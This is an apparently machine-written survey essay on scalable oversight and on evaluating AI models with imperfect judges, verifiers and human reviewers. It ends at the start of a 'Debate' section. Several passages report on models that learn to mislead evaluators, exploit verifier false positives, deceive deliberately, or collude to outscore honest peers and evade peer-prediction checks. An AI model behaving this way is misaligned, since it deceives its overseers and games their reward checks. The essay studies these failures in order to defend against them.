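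An evaluation can't rely on the judge's verdicts alone. Suppose the judge answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and two models get all of those right, plus another 5% of the questions for the first model and another 10% for the second. The judge agrees with the first model on 95% of questions and with the second on 90%, so it ranks the better model lower. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that a judge always reverses the ranking of models that improve on it in this way. Even a very accurate judge can misrank models. If it is right 95% of the time, it can overrate one model by five percentage points and underrate another by five, so it can't reliably rank models less than ten points apart.

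A few trusted labels can correct this. The company audits a random sample, has the judge assess both the sample and a much larger batch, and computes

estimate = accuracy in the audits + λ × (judge's approval rate in the batch − its approval rate in the audited sample).

The second term corrects for chance variation in which changes are audited. Suppose the judge is right about 90% of the student's changes, catching every real mistake but also wrongly flagging 10% of all changes. It then flags 20% of changes, half of them correctly. If it flags 21% of the audited sample, that sample probably contains half a percentage point more flawed changes than usual. The best λ is therefore ½, and an audited accuracy of 89% becomes an estimate of 89.5%.

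How much the judge helps depends on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the truth. With unlimited verdicts, the correction is worth as much as multiplying the number of trusted labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²).

For this judge ρ² is 0.44 and the multiplier is 1.8, so 222 audits would give as precise an estimate as 400 without the judge. This is the best a judge with 90% accuracy can do here. If half of its mistakes were false alarms and half were missed flaws, the multiplier would be 1.25 and the company would need about 320 audits.

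Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is no more accurate about the model's work than the model is at its task. The multiplier is then at most 2, however many verdicts the judge supplies. They also prove that, when the verdicts are yes or no, no other unbiased method can do better with the same data. The limit applies to any substitute for trusted labels, including verdicts from a panel of crowd workers or the engineer's colleagues.

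They measured the multiplier on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, it was below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often far below 2. Letting the judge report probabilities raised the multiplier a little, but not above 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged a stronger model. These models are old, but newer judges would face the same limit when assessing models more accurate than themselves, because the theorem depends only on which of the two is more accurate.

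The limit is looser when checking an answer is easier than producing one. A judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model could in principle make a set of trusted labels as useful as one eight times larger, which may be realistic for code with good tests. Dividing the items into groups and correcting each group separately could also avoid the theorem's limit, though in the paper's tests it seldom reduced the labels needed by more than a factor of two compared with grouping without a judge.

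If the judge's error rates are known from previous tests, assuming they still hold can reduce the number of trusted labels needed. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate of the model's accuracy, much as we worked backwards from the lenient reviewer's approvals earlier. But a judge's errors can vary greatly from one model to another, and a new model may make a kind of mistake the judge has never had to catch.

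### Specialists who can rule answers out

Some questions span so many fields that nobody can supply a trusted label. A cardiologist may not know what is causing a patient's symptoms but be certain that it is not the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such statements, known as *complementary labels*.

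Each question has K possible answers, and each answer has a specialist. For every question, the company picks one specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer lies in that person's field. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, while a "no" rules out one answer. Because the specialist is picked at random, the ruled-out answer is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones.

Let A be the system's accuracy and q the share of "no" cases in which it avoids the ruled-out option. When the system is right, it always avoids that option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that this is the one the specialist ruled out is 1/(K − 1). So

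1 − q = (1 − A)/(K − 1),

which rearranges to

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time has an accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

Multiplying by K − 1 also magnifies chance errors. To match the precision of a given number of ordinary labels, the company needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many complementary labels. That is 3.9 times as many for four options and 70% accuracy, and 71 times as many for 16 options and 20% accuracy.

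Yin and colleagues tested the formula on several benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano scored 78.0% on the full answer key of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Estimates from 300 complementary labels averaged 77.0%, but their standard error was about 8 points, compared with 2.4 for 300 ordinary labels. Combining ordinary labels with a larger number of complementary ones reduced the standard error to 1.8 points. On abstracts of medical papers sorted by type of disease, the estimated accuracy was 68.8% from complementary labels and 70.4% from ordinary ones.

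They also used the estimates as the score in an automated search for better ways to organise AI agents. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on questions in science, mathematics and medicine. (For each search method, they tried both q and the corrected accuracy as the score and reported whichever did better.)

The researchers generated every "no" from the answer key instead of asking cardiologists or other specialists, so the experiments confirm the algebra but do not test whether specialists can rule out the wrong options. Small failures by specialists would make a system look less accurate than it is. Suppose a specialist whose field does contain the answer wrongly says "no" 20% of the time, perhaps because the case is unusual. With four options, a system that is right 70% of the time would appear to be right 59% of the time, and a perfect one 81%.

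The opposite failure is more dangerous. Suppose that whenever the system is wrong, it picks a tempting answer that the relevant specialist can't rule out, so the specialist declines to reply. The remaining specialists rule out only options that the system never chose, so q and the estimated accuracy are both 100%. The "yes" answers would reveal these errors, because the system would match only 70% of them. But if the task is so hard that no specialist can confirm the right answer, there won't be any "yes" answers.

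Yin and colleagues suggest using the method for debugging, where the engineers responsible for each component can say that a fault isn't theirs. This makes sense once everyone knows there is a fault. But the engineer's company wants to know whether a change has a fault at all, and nobody can rule out "no fault" without finding one. With only two options, the formula becomes A = q, since ruling out one answer is the same as giving the other. The method therefore helps when several people each have part of the necessary knowledge, but not when a flaw is one that none of them would recognise.

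### Checks that need no labels

Evaluators can catch some of a model's mistakes without knowing any correct answers. If a model predicts that the men's 100-metre world record will be slower in 2036 than in 2032, at least one prediction is wrong, because a record can't get worse. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) generalized this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They look for questions whose correct answers must satisfy a known relation, then test whether the model's answers satisfy it.

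Contradictions between a model's answers reveal a minimum error rate, but not which answers are wrong. If a model contradicts itself on 10% of separate pairs of yes-or-no questions, at least 5% of its answers are wrong.

Fluri and colleagues tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Leela rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game, so the rating should stay the same. It changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% once Black had played it. A beginner could see that something was wrong, even though no human could say what most of the ratings should be.

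Contradictions like these become harder to find as models improve. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced them by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that looked for contradictions found up to nine times as many of the more serious ones as random sampling did.

Passing a consistency check proves much less than failing one. In Fluri and colleagues' tests of forecasting, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 points in 10.9% of cases. Prompting it to consider both questions together reduced this to 2.9% but did not make it more consistent in general. Its answers to reworded versions of the same question then differed by more than 20 points in 17.3% of cases, up from 12.5%.

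*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. It scored each contradiction by the guaranteed profit available from betting against the forecaster. If a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a gambler can guarantee a profit by betting against both. Some checks predicted accuracy well. For one rule about conditional probabilities, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another, but for the check on opposites it was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second.

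Paleka and colleagues also adjusted a forecaster's answers to remove contradictions. The answers became more consistent under the rules they adjusted for, but not reliably more accurate. They point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question would pass several of the checks.

Removing a contradiction can make a good answer worse. Suppose a model gives an event a 90% chance and its opposite 40%. The smallest adjustment that makes them add up to 100% changes them to 75% and 25%. If the event happens, 75% was a worse forecast than 90%. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, compared several ways of reconciling forecasts from GPT-5.1. Two of them removed every contradiction that the researchers measured. One, a mathematical adjustment, reduced the squared error of the forecasts by 2.8%, while the other, a language model with no special training,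 increased it by 4.0%. The best method reduced the error by 9.3% and removed most of the contradictions, but the researchers had trained it on the outcomes of past events, which are trusted labels.

The same problem arises when researchers look for the truth inside a model. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search. Like one of the methods Wen and colleagues' agents found, it looks for a signal that takes opposite values for contradictory statements, here the same question answered "yes" and answered "no". The loss also favours confident probabilities, which rules out a signal that is always 50%. The hope was that few signals other than truth would behave this way.

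In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that arbitrary features can satisfy these conditions. For example, a signal could mark the "yes" version as true whenever the question mentions a password, and the "no" version as true otherwise. This signal would be perfectly consistent and confident, but unrelated to the right answer. In their experiments, the method and others like it tended to find whichever feature was most prominent in the model's internal state.

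A student that has learned the engineer's blind spot could pass consistency checks in the same way. It would approve insecure password storage and deny that the change was unsafe, however the company worded the question. Contradictions are still a good place to use some of the audits, since each one must contain a mistake. The company has to use the rest to audit changes where the student's answers are consistent.

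## When training rewards the supervisors' mistakes

Nearly every method so far assumes that supervisors make their errors before the student learns anything. Under that assumption, the student may copy the engineer's blind spot, but it can't affect how many of the changes she reviews fall into it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes those changes, and training makes it write more of whatever she approves, so a mistake that was rare at first can become common.

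Suppose a judge gives 99% of answers the score they deserve, which is never above 9 out of 10, and gives a 10 to the other 1%, all of which are bad. An answer picked at random has a 1% chance of being overrated. If the model writes 100 answers and we keep the one with the highest score, we get a bad answer whenever at least one of the 100 is overrated, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 500 answers, the probability is over 99%, even though the judge still scores about 99% of answers correctly.

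If the overrated answers came from random slips, scoring the winner a second time would usually expose the mistake. But if they come from a blind spot, the second score will also be 10, and a model in training can learn what such answers have in common. If each round of training doubled the odds of an overrated answer, the share of such answers would grow from 1% to 56% after seven rounds and 91% after ten.

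### Optimising too hard

Developers seldom have people rate every output during training, and usually use a reward model instead. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its score as the true score. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell.

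When they simply kept the best-rated of n answers, the true score followed the formula

d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole improvement is gone. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to data with n up to 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction for n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

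The preference labels in this experiment contained no errors, because they always marked the answer with the higher true score as the better one. The small reward models made mistakes only because their capacity and data were limited, so clean labels alone did not prevent the decline.

Gao and colleagues also explain why random noise can't be the main cause of the fall in quality. Suppose the predicted score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. An answer that scores two points above average is then, on average, one point above average in quality. More optimisation therefore still raises quality, but only half as fast as it raises the score. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to the shift towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for instance, the reward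 model may keep rewarding length well past the point where length helps.

Larger reward models and more preference data both delayed the decline. A penalty for moving away from the original model did not improve the trade-off and had much the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and found that combining several reward models reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

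How much further can a developer safely optimise with more data? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. They prove this for a simplified model and confirm it in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of M. If we ignore constants, doubling the improvement that 1,000 comparisons support would take about a trillion. Random errors in the comparisons change the constants but not the form of the law.

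These experiments used a model in place of people, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (This is a different Wen from the one who had AI agents search for training methods.) They trained models in the ordinary way, without intending to make them deceptive, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. After the training, people approved more answers, including more of the wrong ones, although the answers were hardly more often correct.

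The evaluators' error rates changed because the model's outputs had changed, not because the evaluators had become less competent. A confusion matrix estimated before training would therefore have been wrong afterwards. The models were small by current standards and the evaluators were short of time, though many code reviewers work under time pressure too.

### Noise corrections for reinforcement learning

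For mathematics and code, developers often replace human ratings with an automatic check, such as comparing the final answer with a key or running tests. They call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The supervisor is then the verifier, the program or model that does the checking. It sometimes accepts wrong answers (false positives) or rejects correct ones (false negatives).

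El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, applied Natarajan's correction for noisy labels to this problem. If ρ₊ is the false positive rate, ρ₋ the false negative rate and r the verifier's reward of 0 or 1, the corrected reward is

(r − ρ₊) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

For our lenient reviewer, with ρ₊ at 0.40 and ρ₋ at 0.05, an approval becomes a reward of 1.09 and a rejection becomes a reward of −0.73. As before, these rewards average out to the true values.

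The correction does less than you would expect from these numbers. GRPO, the widely used training method in the paper's title, takes each answer's reward and subtracts the average reward for the group of answers to the same question. This removes the constant part of the correction and leaves only a division by 0.55. If the error rates are the same for every answer, the division changes how strongly training favours certain answers, but not which ones it favours. The strength still matters when training also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, because noise weakens the reward but not the penalty. Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which would cancel the correction entirely, so El Mansouri and colleagues replace that divisor with an estimate of what the spread would be without noise.

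They estimated the two error rates from about 1,500 school mathematics problems with known answers, making half of the answers wrong and checking which ones the verifier accepted. One reward model accepted 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones. Correcting for these errors raised the accuracy of a small Llama model from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming problems, where another reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 points and 0.1 points.

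Even without a correction, random errors often do limited damage. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) relates the outcome to the verifier's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, which is 0.55 for our reviewer. If the difference is positive, the model learns more slowly but reaches the same final result. If it is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, the model gets worse. This result assumes no penalty for moving away from the original model. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with such a penalty, noise also lowers the final accuracy. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that flipping the rewards for up to 15% of groups of answers lowered performance by less than two points, but flipping them for 10% of individual answers lowered it more.

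### Errors a model can learn to trigger

These corrections assume that the model can't influence the error rates. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when it can. The study trained small models on arithmetic with a perfect verifier, then added verifier errors that depended on some feature of the answer. When the verifier wrongly rejected answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format, and their progress was only delayed. When it wrongly accepted answers with a certain feature, the models learned to produce that feature, and their true accuracy either stalled or collapsed.

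The false positive rate at the start did not predict which would happen. A rare error could ruin the training if the model occasionally produced the feature by chance and got a higher reward for it. The damage was worst when the habit the model learned also interfered with the arithmetic.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and also concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Noise corrections worked against errors that depend only on whether the answer is right. One correction failed on wrong labels taken from the model's own mistakes, even when it was given the true error rates. Nobody has tested either of the main corrections against false positives that a model can exploit. The evidence is also narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

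Error rates can also change just because the model improves. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a verifier without an answer key caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. The study did not involve reinforcement learning, but the drop is worrying for anyone training a model with a supervisor that doesn't improve along with it.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that in general a developer can't detect the problem from the training records. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of a model's answers at first and 80% later, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong grows from 30% to 50%. Correct answers have fallen from 42% of the total to 40%, but the developer sees only the rise from 60% to 80%. The records would be identical if every accepted answer were correct. No adjustment based only on the records can therefore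 guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers, because an adjustment that helps when some accepted answers are wrong does harm when all of them are correct.

Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers. For each error found, the method works out a change to the model that would make such errors less likely, then removes the part of that change that would slow the growth in acceptance. They tried this on a small language model that had to replace digits according to rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. After ordinary training, 99.4% of answers were accepted but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

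The result is impressive for a single, simple kind of error, but the engineer's company could not afford three-week audits of a quarter of all approved changes. Audits also have to happen often enough as the model trains. Gupta and Joshi report that in the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, replacing the faulty verifier with a perfect one at every tenth step was enough to prevent a stall, but preventing a collapse required replacing it at every second step.

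### Paying for honest reports

Economists and computer scientists who study information elicitation consider supervisors who choose their answers to gain something, which most models of label noise don't. Their problem is easy if the truth will eventually be known, as *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) explains. A *proper scoring rule* pays people based on their forecast and the outcome, so that they expect to earn the most by stating what they believe. One such rule pays the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. But the engineer's company may never learn whether a change was sound.

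It could pay reviewers for agreeing with each other, but that can reward lying. Suppose 80% of changes are sound, and a reviewer notices a problem in 70% of flawed changes and 10% of sound ones. When she notices a problem, there is a 64% chance that the change is flawed, but a 52% chance that a second reviewer will call it fine. She is therefore more likely to agree with the second reviewer if she calls it fine too.

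*Peer prediction*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, avoids this by turning her report into a forecast:

1. The company works out what each report implies about the second reviewer. If she honestly says "problem", the second reviewer has a 48% chance of saying the same. If she honestly says "fine", that chance is 15%.
2. It treats her report as if she had stated that probability.
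3. It pays her by the logarithmic rule, depending on what the second reviewer says.

If she notices a problem and the second reviewer is honest, she expects a score of −0.69 for saying so and −1.01 for saying "fine". (Adding a constant would make the payments positive.) However, the company has to know the 80%, 70% and 10% in advance. Reviewers could also cheat together by all saying "fine" every time, which would give each a score of −0.16, whereas honest reviewers average −0.48.

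Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) asks people for the missing information. Each reviewer gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The rest, called the information score, is

log(actual share giving the answer / predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. In an example from *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013), an answer that half the people give when they predicted a quarter is "surprisingly common" and scores well. If they had predicted three quarters, it would score badly. With a large crowd of reviewers like ours, the scores are:

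| Change and report | Actual share | Predicted share | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, "problem" | 70% | 34% | 0.73 |
| Flawed, "fine" | 30% | 60% | −0.70 |
| Sound, "problem" | 10% | 16% | −0.50 |
| Sound, "fine" | 90% | 81% | 0.10 |

A reviewer who notices a problem doesn't know which kind of change she has, so she weighs the two possibilities and expects 0.28 for saying "problem" and −0.41 for saying "fine". A reviewer who notices nothing expects 0.04 for "fine" and −0.40 for "problem". Each reviewer therefore does best by being honest if everyone else is, which makes honesty a *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) gives a general reason, which is that the method in effect rewards people for how much information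 their reports carry about other people's, and distorting a report can't add information.

The method needs many respondents, as *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out, and they must start with the same beliefs about how answers are distributed. Researchers have argued about which beliefs people can plausibly share. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) rejects the assumption that people hold the same beliefs after making an observation, and assumes only that they start with the same beliefs and update them reasonably.

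Asking supervisors to predict each other's answers can sometimes reveal a mistake that most of them share. In the earlier example, only one of nine reviewers knew that a way of storing passwords was insecure. If the eight who approve expect 1% of reviewers to reject the change, and the ninth, who knows how few people understand the problem, expects 10%, the average prediction is 2%. The actual share is one in nine, or 11%. A rule that picks the answer more common than predicted would therefore reject the change, whereas Dawid and Skene's method would approve it. *Machine Truth Serum* (2019) applies this comparison of actual and predicted shares to the labels of machine classifiers. But the rule would also reject a change over one reviewer's baseless objection if nobody expected it, and it can't reveal a flaw that no reviewer sees.

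### A weak expert and strong participants

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models. Several models, the participants, answer a question. A separate and possibly much weaker model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer served as help gets the score

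log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

The expert does not have to decide which answer is correct. If reading the source's answer raises the expert's probability from 2% to 6%, the source scores log 3, or 1.10. If it lowers the probability from 2% to 1%, the source scores log 0.5, or −0.69.

Qiu and colleagues restate a known theorem for this score. If all participants and experts share the same prior, meaning the same beliefs about how the participants' answers are related, then everyone being honest is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium has a higher expected payoff. Always answering "fine" no longer works, because an answer that never varies gives the expert no information and scores zero. But another equilibrium may have the same expected payoff as honesty. If all the participants swapped "fine" and "problem", and the expert knew it, their answers would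 predict one another just as well.

The paper's second theorem drops the shared prior and shows that honesty is approximately an equilibrium if there are many participants and experts with diverse beliefs. It still assumes that both groups' beliefs come from the same population, which is hard to picture for a superhuman model and a weak expert. Both theorems also require the expert to report the probabilities that its prior implies, which are hard for a tiny model to calculate when the written answers are long. The paper's argument therefore has to depend mostly on its experiments.

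In the main experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then trained it again on pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores. The expert model had only 0.135 billion parameters. The second round of training recovered most of the accuracy lost in the first, and worked better than using either the same small model or a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary LLM judge.

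They also compared how well the scores separated honest answers from deliberately deceptive ones. LLM judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out much of the answer alone, but a weak one has to rely on the witness, so an honest witness helps the weak juror more and a dishonest one does them more harm.

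Detecting deliberate deception is different from finding the correct answer, and for that the advantage of small experts has an uncomfortable side. With participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between score and correctness was:

| Size of expert or judge | 0.135B | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| LLM judge | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

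Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but the negative ones mean that the larger experts tended to give wrong answers higher scores than right ones. Across groups of questions, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest using tasks with known answers to choose the expert, but the company would again have to assume that the choice carries over to tasks without known answers.

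### When models don't play along

An equilibrium describes what rational players would do, and a language model may not act like a rational player. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the Bayesian truth serum as a reward, treating several answers from one model to the same question as the crowd. The rate at which the model changed its answer under pressure from a user fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. But two variants that also make honesty an equilibrium did not reduce sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the benefit came from the extra reward for rarer answers and not from the equilibrium. If so, proving that a mechanism makes honesty an equilibrium is a poor guide to whether it will work.

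There is some evidence that peer prediction works on models that never trained on its score. Qiu and colleagues tested it on Wen and colleagues' 2024 model, which had learned to mislead people through ordinary feedback training, and weaker experts again did better. In their own training experiment, however, Qiu and colleagues used a fixed set of answers that they had scored beforehand, so the model could not try new answers and adjust to the expert's scores. An expert with 135 million parameters probably has blind spots, and I would want to see the score hold up under full reinforcement learning before relying on it.

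Collusion is a harder problem because an equilibrium rules out gains only for a participant that deviates alone, whereas training changes all the participants together if they are copies of one model. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four participants with one, two or three deceivers. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceivers outscored the honest participants whenever they made up at least half of the group. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the honest participants still scored higher when the group was evenly split, and the results were mixed with three deceivers. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that a large group can't raise its information score by agreeing on a common rule for distorting its answers. This removes the incentive to collude for a higher score, but models may still collude to hide something for other reasons, even if doing so lowers their score.

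Shared errors defeat these methods even if everyone is honest. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that the truth serum elicits what the model believes, which may be false. The errors of LLM judges are strongly correlated, so one model's misconception often helps predict another's answer, and peer prediction rewards answers that do this. The human simulator in the diamond vault example would also score well if the other participants answered as people would. Peer prediction could help the engineer's company if a reviewer or a model has noticed a flaw and would rather not mention it. But if none of them knows that the password storage is insecure, they will honestly answer "fine" and the company will reward them for it.

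## Helping supervisors judge work beyond their ability

The methods so far assume that the engineer has approved insecure password storage and try to limit the damage. Scalable oversight tries to help her make a better judgment, usually with help from a model that knows more than she does.

A confusion matrix describes a supervisor working alone, but when she has help, her error rates also depend on the helper. Suppose she approves 40% of flawed changes on her own, and a model that reviews the changes before she does identifies the flaw in 70% of the flawed ones. If she recognises every flaw the model shows her, and its misses are unrelated to hers, she approves 12% of flawed changes (0.4 × 0.3). If the model misses only flaws that she would miss too, she approves 30%. Help can also make a supervisor worse, because the model may report flaws that don't exist and lead her to reject sound changes.

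### Sandwiching

To test whether help works, researchers need a task where they can establish the truth but the supervisors can't. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to do this in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues developed it into an experimental design. They call it *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts.

1. Non-experts use or train the model until they are confident that it does the task reliably. They get no help from experts, not even from books.
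2. Experts assess the result and compare it with what the model achieves under their own supervision.
3. If the non-experts failed, the researchers improve the method and try again.

In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to make GPT-3 give only sound medical advice, and they may not consult a doctor or the medical literature. The goal is a method that works the first time, because nobody will have the expertise to judge a superhuman model's work.

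Bowman and colleagues' own experiment was simpler. Participants could only chat with a fixed model with 52 billion parameters, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. One task used exam questions from MMLU, and the other used QuALITY questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with a limit of five minutes per question.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
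| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than either did alone, even though the model was often wrong. The participants asked it for separate facts before asking for an answer, asked in a fresh conversation whether each option was true or false, and asked for quotations they could look up in the story. However, they saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked. The researchers also excluded one of the five participants in each task for doing too well without help.

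The model raised people's confidence on MMLU more than their accuracy. Their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, and they went from slightly underconfident to overconfident. When the confidence of the group's vote was at the scale's maximum of 99%, the vote was right 81% of the time. A company that skipped audits whenever its reviewers felt sure would miss many such errors.

### Critiques

In the simplest procedure, one model answers, a critic model describes what is wrong with the answer, and the supervisor reads both before deciding. This relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. The engineer might never suspect the password code, but if the critic shows her how to read a stored password, she can try it herself in a minute. If the critic only says that the code is insecure, she has to decide whether to believe the critic.

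*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier evidence that model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, although critics sometimes invent problems. A 2022 study it covers found that larger models are better critics, but their answers are also harder to criticise. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether critics keep up with the models they criticise.

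Elasky and colleagues ran their own tests on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model wrote a solution, the same model acting as critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the strong model also defended its solution to the judge without a critic. In three of five pairings of strong model and judge, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. These judges endorsed wrong solutions less often and rejected correct ones hardly more often. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two pairings.

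In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the failed pairings, the two were about equally good at this, and the judge checked much less after seeing the critic's opinion, which it treated as testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but a company could test for both conditions before relying on a critic. It would need trusted labels to compare the critic with the judge.

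### Splitting the task into parts

A supervisor who can't judge a whole task may be able to judge its parts. In *iterated amplification*, which Paul Christiano and co-authors proposed in 2018, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts for copies of a model to answer. The model then learns to produce the combined answer on its own, and its improved copies help with harder questions. In *recursive reward modelling*, people train assistants on the easier task of evaluating work, then use them to evaluate harder work. Huang and colleagues point to a version for code, in which people supervise a difficult program as a set of smaller functions.

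All of these assume that people can judge the parts and that correct parts make a correct whole. Even small error rates add up. If someone judges each of 20 parts correctly 98% of the time, independently, all 20 judgements are correct only 67% of the time. Some flaws also appear only when the parts are combined. One function may store whatever text it receives, and another may pass it a user's password. Each may look harmless, but together they store the password unprotected.

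*Automated alignment is harder than you think* questions whether people can judge even the parts of a research task. Deciding whether a new model is secretly working against its developers, for instance, requires judging how much an experiment on a different model matters. Experts may disagree about that no matter how finely they divide the question. Splitting the task is still worthwhile if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of such research.

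*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for people making mistakes when they carry out checks. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person misapplies the check. If these rates are 20% and 10%, a false claim passes one check at most 30% of the time and three independent checks at most 2.7% of the time. Repeating a check won't help, though, if the person misunderstands it.

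### Crowds that check one another

Crowdsourcing researchers were already dividing work among unreliable people in 2010, when Michael Bernstein and co-authors presented Soylent, a word-processor add-in that sent documents to paid online workers for editing. Some workers did as little as possible, and others made changes nobody wanted. Soylent therefore divided each job into three stages:

1. **Find.** Several workers mark passages that need attention, and the system keeps those that enough of them agree on.
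2. **Fix.** Other workers each propose a revision of one passage.
3. **Verify.** A third group votes out bad revisions.

In a proofreading test, the workers caught 67% of the errors, compared with 30% for the word processor's grammar checker. Later systems divided larger jobs. CrowdForge (2011) had workers outline an article, collect facts for each section and combine them into text, while Turkomatic had workers decide for themselves how to split a task.

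Like iterated amplification, these workflows replace one large judgement with many small ones and need a way to combine the results. But the workers who verify a revision are about as capable as those who wrote it, and most of them can recognise a bad sentence, so dividing the work protects against carelessness without adding expertise.

The workers also have little reason to argue for a bad revision. An AI helper may have an incentive to do so if its training rewards winning the supervisor's approval, and it may be capable enough to make a false answer look better than the true one. The verification stage has no opposing expert to point out the error.

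### Debate

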